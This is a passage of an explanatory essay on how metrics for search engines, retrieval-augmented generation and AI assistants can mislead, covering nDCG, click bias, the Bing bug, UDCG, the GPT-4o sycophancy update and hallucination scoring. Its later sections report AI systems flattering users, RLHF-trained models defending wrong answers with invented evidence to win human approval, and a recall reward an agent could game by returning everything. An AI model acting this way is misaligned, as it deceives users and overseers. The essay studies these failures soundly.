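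To build a labelled test set, evaluators collect queries, run them through several search systems, and ask assessors to grade the results, for instance from 0 for useless to 3 for excellent. At TREC, assessors devise the topics themselves before grading, so they know what each query means. Thomas and colleagues cite Ian Soboroff's account of six contractors working for two to four weeks on one TREC track, which typically has only a few tens of queries. Larger test sets rely on people who never had the need behind the query, and increasingly on language models. In an earlier study by Thomas and others, a language model's labels matched the gold labels more often than those of third-party human assessors did. But human grades are a modest standard, since assessors who see two nearly identical documents for the same need give both the same grade only 76–85% of the time.

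A ranking score turns the grades into one number for each list of results. A common choice is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It starts by adding up the grades, after dividing each by a number that grows with its position in the list:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the grade of the result at position i. Suppose an engine returns three pages and puts the useless one first.

| Position | Grade | Divisor | Contribution |
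|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The total is 2.89. The best possible order of grades is 3, 2, 0, which totals 4.26, so the list's nDCG is 2.89/4.26, or 0.68. Swapping the first two pages would raise it to 0.94.

The calculation contains judgements about value. A common variant replaces a grade g with 2^g − 1, so an excellent page (grade 3) counts for 7 and a good one (grade 2) counts for 3. With plain grades, a list graded 2, 2, 0 scores higher than one graded 3, 0, 0, by 3.26 to 3. With the variant, the list with the excellent page scores higher, by 7 to 4.89. The right formula depends on whether a searcher would swap one excellent page for two good ones.

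The instructions to assessors also matter, and could have hidden the value of hyperlinks in the early TREC tests. Someone who types the name of an airline probably wants the airline's own site, and thousands of pages link to it. If assessors give full marks to any page about the airline, a news story scores as well as the home page, and a system that uses links to find the home page gains nothing.

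### Clicks and position

Clicks come from people with real needs, but searchers look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom. The chance that a page gets a click is roughly

P(click) = P(searcher looks at that position) × P(searcher clicks after looking),

and only the second factor depends on the page. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. A page that attracts 10% of the people who see it will get clicks from 9% of searchers if it is in first place. A page that attracts 40% will get clicks from only 8% if it is in fifth place. An engine that ranks by clicks will keep the worse page on top.

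Engineers can correct for this by dividing each page's click rate by the chance that searchers looked at its position, which gives 10% and 40% in the example. They estimate those chances by swapping results at random in a small share of searches and measuring how the clicks change. However, a click at a position that 1% of people look at then counts as a hundred clicks, so a few accidental ones can distort the total. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of misleading titles on clicks.

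The divisor in nDCG reflects the same reading habits. According to *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), the traditional ranking scores all assume that people pay less attention as they work down a list. This is reasonable for a ranking score, because a good page that few people reach delivers less value. In click data, however, the same habit makes a page look better or worse than it is.

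Even the count of clicks can be wrong. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a Microsoft experiment in which extra code ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. This happened because browsers sometimes drop the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of those messages time to get through.

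### The Bing bug

The best-known case in the same paper is an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An A/B test splits users at random between two versions of a service to compare them. A bug in the Bing test gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both numbers were close to the long-term goals of Bing's executives, which included a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. But users who got bad results had to search again, which raised the query count, and they found the advertisements more attractive by comparison, which raised revenue. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these were the right metrics for experiments, Bing should degrade its results on purpose. They compare the gain to that of a shop that raises its prices and earns more for a while, then loses its customers.

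To find a better metric, they split the monthly query count into three factors:

queries/month = users/month × sessions/user × queries/session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users each version gets. Queries per session is ambiguous. More queries may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimise queries per session only if people complete their tasks. They call sessions per user the key metric to increase. It should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

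The total number of queries is misleading because it can rise when results get worse. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If those users later become annoyed and drop to 9 sessions a month, it falls to 19,800, below where it started. A two-week experiment may record only the increase.

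Kohavi and colleagues do not report what happened to sessions per user during the bug, so their case for the metric rests on reasoning rather than on that experiment. The metric also rises when a person fails to find something, gives up, and tries again 31 minutes later, because the second attempt counts as a new session. Kohavi and colleagues say they would count tasks instead of sessions if they had a good way to identify them. Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely, because running an experiment for longer does little to narrow the uncertainty about the percentage change. An organisation that wants quick answers will be tempted to go back to queries and revenue.

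### Which average

Once experimenters have chosen a metric, they still have to choose what to average it over. Thomas and colleagues report that the results of A/B tests at Bing differed by 20% depending on whether analysts aggregated them by interaction, session or person.

Such a gap can arise just because some people search more than others. Suppose nine people make one search each, a tenth person makes 91, and half of all searches succeed. A new version raises the success rate to 60% for the nine light users and lowers it to 45% for the heavy user. Averaged over searches, success falls from 50% to about 46%. Averaged over people, it rises to about 59%. Someone who cares about the number of failed searches should reject the new version, but someone who cares about how many people the engine serves well might accept it. In Bing's case, Thomas and colleagues think an unreliable sampling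 process is the more likely explanation, which would make the gap a measurement fault rather than a question of values.

### Whether ranking scores predict success

Ranking scores are useful only if systems with higher scores serve people better, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer tested mean average precision (MAP), a score that is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the list. They found little or no relationship between MAP and how long searchers took over a task or how many relevant documents they found. Thomas and colleagues cite several other studies that found ranking scores invalid. They class a 2008 study by Azzah Al-Maskari and others as finding the scores valid but insensitive.

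In laboratory studies, researchers have reported broadly good correlations between standard ranking scores and what people say about their searches. For example, in 2023 Nuo Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation between these scores and self-reported satisfaction.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Time on a task depends on the person as well as the list of results, and people compensate for poor results by skimming faster or rewording the query. Satisfaction follows the quality of the list more directly, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so a metric's agreement with satisfaction supports it less than agreement with task success would. A large rise in a ranking score probably means the engine is better, but a small rise is poor evidence of this, especially since Peter Bailey and others found that query wording caused more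 variation in scores than the choice of topic or system did.

Ranking scores are even less informative when the system and the evaluation use the same judge, as in Clarke and Dietz's UMBRELA submission to TREC. Suppose the judge grades one page in ten wrongly. A system that copies the judge's grades, errors included, gets a perfect score, while one that grades every page correctly scores lower because it disagrees with the judge on a tenth of the pages.

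Thomas and colleagues argue that banning language models from evaluation would not solve this. A human assessor's ranking would also score perfectly if the same assessor graded it. Soboroff's more general condition is that the evaluation has to predict what searchers want better than the system does. Once a system matches its evaluation, further progress requires improving the evaluation.

### When a language model reads the results

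In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages for a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The model takes in all the passages together, whereas a person reads down the list and stops when satisfied. Trappolini and colleagues tested how this difference affects ranking scores by moving one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones. With Qwen 7B and 500 questions, answer accuracy was lowest when the passage was in the middle and recovered towards the end, while the ranking score nDCG fell with every step down the list.

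This effect of position may matter little in practice, since the same researchers found that learning a separate weight for each position hardly improved their predictions of accuracy. The irrelevant passages are a larger problem. A person can dismiss a page that is on the right subject but lacks the answer, whereas a language model may use it to produce a wrong answer. Trappolini and colleagues measure a passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model, given only that passage and the question, answers despite instructions to decline if the passage doesn't contain enough information.

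They then gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages had a distracting effect above 0.8 than when it was below 0.2. Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, and Qwen 7B's from 87.8% to 78.7%. The two sets of passages would get the same score on every traditional ranking metric.

Irrelevant passages can do more harm when they come from a better retriever. Trappolini and colleagues cite work by Florin Cuconasu and others in which random passages did no harm but passages on a related subject did. They also cite research by Bowen Jin and colleagues, who found that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers distract models more than those from weak ones. A strong retriever makes fewer mistakes, but the passages it wrongly selects look more like answers.

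A passage that counts as relevant may also be no help, because many tests count a passage as relevant if it contains the expected answer as a string of text. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the question "When was The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy made?", for which 1978 is an accepted answer. The retrieved passage mentions 1978 only as the year of an award, and the model responded with the title of the radio series. A model can also answer correctly after reading a passage that fails this test. Asked who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?", the model correctly named Bing Crosby although the passage didn't mention him, presumably because it had learned the answer in training.

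Some retrieval scores barely correlate with answer quality. Recall is the share of the relevant items that a system returns. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), recall of the right documents correlated at only 0.05 with evaluators' average scores. The study instead adopted a different recall measure, which correlated at 0.35 but still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in those scores.

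*ANN Search* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of recall. Large systems usually use a fast approximate method to find the stored passages closest to a query, and engineers measure the method's recall as the share of the truly closest passages it finds. When this recall was lowered from 100% to 40%, answer quality barely changed on three datasets. A plausible reason is that the replacement passages were nearly as close to the query and often just as useful. Paying for more computing power to restore the lost recall would have improved the answers little.

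### Metrics based on usefulness to the model

One remedy is to score each passage by how much it helps generate a correct answer. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls this the passage's utility and describes two ways to measure it. A language model can judge the passage directly, or researchers can check how much the passage improves the system's performance or raises the probability of the known answer. The second method is closer to the objective, but it only works for questions whose answers are already known.

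Trappolini and colleagues propose a score called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). A relevant passage has a utility u equal to the probability that the model answers when it reads that passage alone. An irrelevant passage has the same quantity with a minus sign, so its utility is its distracting effect counted as a loss. For k passages,

UDCG = σ[(1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻],

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the positive and negative utilities, γ is usually 1/3, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Take one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant passages each have a utility of −0.1, UDCG is 0.54. If they each have −0.9, it is 0.49. nDCG would be the same in both cases.

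To compare the scores, they made ten random sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by whether the model answered correctly, declined or answered wrongly. They then correlated that ranking with each score. These correlations are averages over six models and five datasets.

| Score | What it uses | Average correlation with answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| eRAG | Text overlap between the known answer and the model's answer from each passage alone | 0.18 |
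| nDCG | Relevance and position | 0.54 |
| Precision | Share of passages that are relevant | 0.58 |
| UDCG | Utility and distraction | 0.64 |

Plain precision did better than nDCG, so discounting by position made the metric worse in this setting. eRAG, an earlier usefulness metric, rates passages by the model's answers but still had a low figure, so this approach does not guarantee a good metric. Trappolini and colleagues attribute the low figure to eRAG comparing texts crudely and not accounting for distraction.

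The experiment favors every score based on relevance, because an answer counted as correct only if at least one of the passages was relevant. UDCG needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The tests covered only English questions with short, checkable answers.

It is also unclear how long the penalty for distraction will be needed. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues that distractors often do less harm to recent models, though not always, and leaves them out of its metric. That metric measures only the share of the most useful available evidence that appears in the retrieved set, regardless of order. The UDCG experiment used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so a developer with a much stronger model should measure the effect of distractors again before trying to reduce it.

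For a long report, the main problem may be that the retrieved documents repeat each other. Suppose a good report needs four facts. Three excellent documents that all contain the same two facts would get a perfect nDCG but cover only half of what the report needs. Three weaker documents that together contain all four would be better. Coverage metrics account for this by counting the distinct facts in the retrieved set, or by giving less credit each time a fact recurs.

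In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested such metrics with 15 combinations of text retrievers and re-rankers on two sets of questions. Better coverage in the retrieved documents consistently went with better coverage in the finished answers, and predicted it more strongly than relevance did. The relationship weakened in pipelines that search repeatedly, since the language model can write another query to fill a gap. Some of the agreement comes from the method, because the same lists of facts defined both scores. Still, a developer whose objective is a complete report can use retrieval coverage as a quick first test, though it doesn't measure whether the report is accurate or well written.

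### Training a retriever on answers

Zhou and Chen went further and used the model's answers to train the retriever. They first measured how much retrieval could improve. Ten existing retrievers each supplied their top passage to the model Llama3-8B for questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. With the best retriever, the model answered 43% of the questions correctly, but for 77%, at least one of the ten led to a correct answer.

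They conclude that much of the necessary knowledge is in the collection and that retrievers fail to find it. This is partly right, but the 77% overstates what better retrieval could achieve. Only 66% of the questions had the answer in at least one of the ten passages, so for at least another 11% the model answered correctly when no passage contained the answer. With ten attempts at each question, the model could also get some right by luck. On PubHealth, a set of health claims to mark true or false, the same calculation gives 92%, against 65% for the best single retriever, but ten varied guesses at a true-or-false question would nearly always include the right one.

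The comparison also shows a gap between relevance and task success. The best retriever's top passage contained the answer for 58% of the questions, so for at least 15% of all questions the model read a passage containing the answer and still answered incorrectly.

Their training method, R3, works as follows:

1. Before training, the system fetches 100 passages for each question. The model answers from each one alone, and a program checks whether its response contains the expected answer.
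2. For each passage, the system also records the probability that the model assigns to the expected answer. This gives two thresholds: the highest probability among the passages that failed and the lowest among those that succeeded.
3. During training, the current retriever fetches 20 passages. A passage counts as good if it makes the expected answer more probable than any failed passage did, and as bad if it makes it less probable than any successful passage did. The system ignores the rest.
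4. The training adjusts the retriever to rate good passages as closer to the question and bad ones as further away.

With the thresholds, the method doesn't have to generate a full answer for every passage. It also drops any question on which all 100 passages succeed or all fail. This helps with cases like the Bing Crosby one, because if the model answers correctly whichever passage it is given, no passage is credited.

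With one passage per question, R3 raised accuracy on all five benchmarks by 2.3 to 8.0 points, or about 5 on average. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.8%. The share of top passages containing the answer, which was the old relevance test, fell from 56.1% to 53.9%, so a developer who relied on that test would have rejected the new retriever.

But the new metric measures the success of only one model, so the training fits the retriever to that model. On PubHealth, accuracy with Llama3-8B rose throughout this training, from 65.7% to 69.5%. When Zhou and Chen gave the same retriever's passages to a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 50.4% in the first quarter of the training and then fell to 46.7%. This resembles the rise and fall in the reward-model experiments. The fall doesn't matter if the objective is good answers from Llama3-8B, but the last three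 quarters of the training did harm if the developer plans to replace that model.

The outcome R3 optimises is also a proxy. It is a match between text strings, so a correct answer under a different name counts as a failure. Zhou and Chen suggest using a language model as the judge, which would fix that problem but introduce the judge's own errors.

### Test questions and real questions

A metric that works well on test questions can still mislead if users ask different ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studies the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. The system gives no answer when it finds no source. Using a language model to improve each query before searching finds more sources but takes much longer, and the researchers wanted to know how often it was necessary.

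More than 90% of the questions that a language model had written from the articles needed the extra step, compared with 27.8% of 1,000 real queries from the system's logs. Real users typed short phrases such as the Danish for "human anatomy", and a search that combined keywords with meaning found a source for most of them. The artificial questions were longer and used a wider vocabulary, so they shared fewer words with the articles. The system could therefore try the combined search first and use the language model only when that search found nothing. Compared with always using the most thorough method, this reduced the average delay by about a third and slightly raised the quality score.

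That quality score depends heavily on whether the system found any source, because a query with no source automatically got the lowest mark. Likewise, "needed" means only that the search without the extra step found nothing, and a search can also return a useless source. The 27.8% therefore measures coverage, and the share of users who would have got a better answer with the extra step could be higher. The gap is so large that the contrast with the artificial questions still holds. A team that relied on those questions would have run a slow step on every query when most didn't need it.

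### A reward for returning everything

A system rewarded for coverage or recall can maximise its score by returning everything. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Stephanie Jarmak describes this flaw in CodeProbe, Jarmak's tool for testing software agents. One task was to find the relevant material in a code repository, and for one day the scoring included a reward based on recall. An agent could get a perfect 1.0 by returning the whole repository. Jarmak noticed the problem and withdrew the reward the next day. The account doesn't mention any agent exploiting it.

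Ordinary search tests avoid the problem by fixing the length of the list. Recall in the first five results is a reasonable score because no system can return more than five. CodeProbe's agents chose how much to return, so they could maximize recall by returning everything, which would be useless. Rewarding an agent's memory only for containing the right note has the same weakness.

Jarmak replaced recall with the F1 score as the default, which also penalises irrelevant material:

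F1 = 2 × (relevant items returned) / (items returned + relevant items that exist).

Suppose five files out of 1,000 are relevant. Returning all 1,000 gives a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.01. Returning five files, four of them relevant, gives a recall and an F1 of 0.8.

F1 is harder to exploit, but Jarmak doesn't claim it is immune, since agents can still learn to return too few files. Adding a file with probability p of being relevant adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if p is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.8 therefore does best by leaving out every file it thinks is less than 40% likely to be relevant. That threshold is far too strict if an extra file takes a few seconds to read and a missing one breaks the program.

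## Measuring assistants by approval, accuracy and lasting benefit

An assistant's developers want to know whether its answers helped, but they rarely see whether its code broke a month later or its advice turned out to be sound. They can record how much users liked an answer, how many test questions the model got right, how much time people say it saved them, and how well people do a task with its help. Researchers have compared each of these measures with something closer to real benefit and found large gaps.

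### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

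In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

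OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the original reward subtracts 0.3 points from a flattering answer, and each of four changes adds back 0.1. With only one change, the answer still loses 0.2 points. With all four, it gains 0.1, so training now favours flattery, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

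In OpenAI's usual checks of the finished update, automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

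The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly repeated the training signal. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the company had just trained the model to get thumbs-up clicks. A model trained for users' approval will do well on a test of that approval, much as a search system that copies its judge scores well with that judge. The expert testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on ordinary users' approval.

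OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. Its first report said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with bad advice that still leaves a user happy after a month.

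An assistant can also please people by siding with the view their question implies. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) tested You.com, Perplexity and Bing Copilot, which search the web and write a summary with citations. On contested questions, 50–80% of the answers were one-sided in favor of the view the question implied. Someone who asks why zoos should exist and someone who asks why they should not may therefore get contradictory answers and both be satisfied. Perplexity wrote the longest answers but did worst in several respects.

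Letting a user's mistake pass is a less visible form of sycophancy. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sturgeon and others that placed a false claim directly beside a user's query. The typical assistant neither repeated the claim as true nor pointed out that it was false. A user who never learns of the mistake has no reason to click thumbs-down.

### Wrong answers that convince people

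Users can sometimes recognise flattery, but approval is a worse guide to quality when they can't tell that an answer is wrong, and training can make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and correctness for each answer, using models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

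One task was reading comprehension. The model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few judges could have read one in full. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a judge had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers ran an average of 34 tests on each program to determine whether it did. In both tasks, they paid judges more for correct decisions.

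The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a general reward model built from users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. The other used a reward model built for this task from judgements that people made without time limits. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
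|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the judges' approval carried some information about correctness before the training. Afterwards it carried very little, and with the task-specific reward the judges did worse than chance.

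The trained reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but still passed every test the judge wrote.

In a pilot of the programming task, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two judges agreed with each other (0.63). Real correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward modeled human approval very well, and training against it produced programs that people approved of.

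The decline resembles the overoptimisation of a reward model, except that here people made the final judgement. The experiment used small models of 7 billion parameters, and only ten students judged the programs. Judges with more time would have caught more errors. But giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough, since the judges' error rate rose most when the reward was built from untimed judgements. An automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in another study, but it did no better than chance on the unplanned flaws in this one.

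### Grading that rewards guessing

When a question has a known answer, developers can count correct answers instead of measuring approval. They want a model that people can rely on, which includes declining to answer when it would otherwise be guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of counting discourages this.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models invent answers partly because of pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers judge that training largely by tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for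 anything else. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Suppose a model has probability p of being right. Its expected score is p if it guesses and 0 if it declines, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score of a guess becomes

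p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the test should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75%, the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula makes it 3.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
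|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is slightly worse by accuracy alone, with 22% correct, but it gave far fewer wrong answers (26%) and declined 52%.

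With a penalty of one point per error, the newer model scores −4 per hundred questions and the older one −51. The newer model still leads if the penalty is only a twentieth of a point, so the older model's higher accuracy makes it preferable only to someone who thinks a wrong answer does practically no harm. When the newer model gave an answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for the older one.

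A 2026 version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether using accuracy as the metric would lead developers to reject a useful safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. Nobody told the models how their answers would be scored.

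| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty of 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Judging from the figures, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9% but also lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points, so a developer competing on accuracy would drop the safeguard.

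As a remedy, both papers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, as some school exams do. Stating a penalty of 1 was alone enough to raise Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the safeguard had. When the question said that declining to answer earned nothing, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so its low accuracy in the table probably reflects caution as well as ignorance.

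With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But at zero, the researchers used a different safeguard, in which the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of declining to answer. Declining still lowers the score when only accuracy counts.

All four models also remained overconfident. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better to decline every question. Penalised scores also have a weakness, since a model that always declines gets 0 and beats both of the models in OpenAI's comparison at a penalty of 1. A very high penalty could train assistants to decline too often to be useful.

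The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm it does. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. People asking ordinary questions rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be. Access to documents doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Believed and measured speed

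When work has no answer key, developers and employers often ask people how much an assistant helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such reports with the time tasks took. For this study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

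Before each task, the programmer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

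Choosing the tasks before the random draw protected the experiment from another misleading metric. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14–51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review. AI can raise all of these counts without getting more work done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues instead measured the time to finish a task defined in advance.

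The programmers reported those times themselves, so the experiment compares two kinds of self-report. Noting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers also examined 143 hours of screen recordings in detail. They looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the rest.

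The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools, used by experts on large projects they knew well, and should not be applied to current assistants. In early 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Its estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but their margins of error included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the speed-up, because many programmers had become unwilling to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, which would tend to exclude the tasks on which AI helped most. This kind of experiment therefore becomes harder to run as people's opinion of assistants rises.

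The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters for longer than the slowdown does. They had months of experience with the tools during the study, yet their estimate of the time saved moved only from 24% to 20%. They saw how long each task took either with the tools or without them, so they could never compare the two times for the same task.

People can also be right that an assistant makes them faster while it creates more work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per submission had all grown several times faster than the gains. The data do not come from a randomised trial, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. Still,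 a survey of individual users is a poor measure of the benefit to a team, because the person who saves an hour is often not the one who reviews the code.

### Immediate and lasting benefit

A developer could avoid self-reports by testing how well people perform with the assistant. This measures how much the assistant helps in the moment. If the developer also wants people to learn, it has to test them later, without the assistant.

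Churina and colleagues ran such a test with Althea, a system that finds evidence about news claims. They randomly assigned 640 people in the United States to three groups. The summary group received Althea's verdict with its sources. The exploratory group worked through the evidence with Althea, choosing among strategies such as examining the source or comparing opposing arguments, and giving their own views as they went. The third group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people to check claims on their own with their usual websites and tools.

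Everyone judged whether each claim was supported, was refuted or lacked enough evidence. About ten days later, those who returned judged claims without Althea. For the first three groups, half of these claims came from the first session and half were new. The self-search group saw only the new ones.

| Group | Correct in first session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
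| Althea, summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Althea, exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |

In the first session, both Althea groups were about 25 points ahead of the news group. Ten days later, they were still 8 or 9 points ahead on the claims they had already checked, but they had no advantage on new claims. Their confidence in their answers to the repeated claims had also fallen back to about the news group's level.

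This part of the experiment is fairly solid, because participants were randomly assigned to the three groups and between 67% and 75% of each group returned. It is also consistent with an earlier, smaller study by Rani and others, where persuasive conversations with an AI about the news improved people's accuracy at once, but their unaided accuracy had declined four weeks later.

The exploratory group's result is more surprising than the summary group's. People in the exploratory group did more than read a verdict, and ten days later they still reported using more checking strategies than the summary group, but the additional strategies did not make them more accurate. A developer who chose reported strategy use as the outcome metric would have concluded that the exploratory version taught people to check facts.

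The self-search group's 16-to-18-point lead on new claims is less certain. The researchers recruited this group separately, and only 45.8% of it returned. To see how much the dropouts could matter, they removed the top 32–39% of the group's scorers, a share set by how far its return rate fell below each other group's. This lowered its average to between 63% and 67%, which was still 4 or 5 points ahead of the other groups but no longer a statistically significant lead. The group also took a shorter test and worked without Althea both times, whereas the Althea groups lost a tool they had practised with.

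Sixteen points is also a lot to gain from one session of searching the web. Churina and colleagues attribute the gain to desirable difficulty, the finding in psychology that harder practice often worsens results at the time but improves memory later. People also remember an answer better if they worked it out themselves. Both effects are well established and could account for part of the lead, but a more motivated group could produce a similar result.

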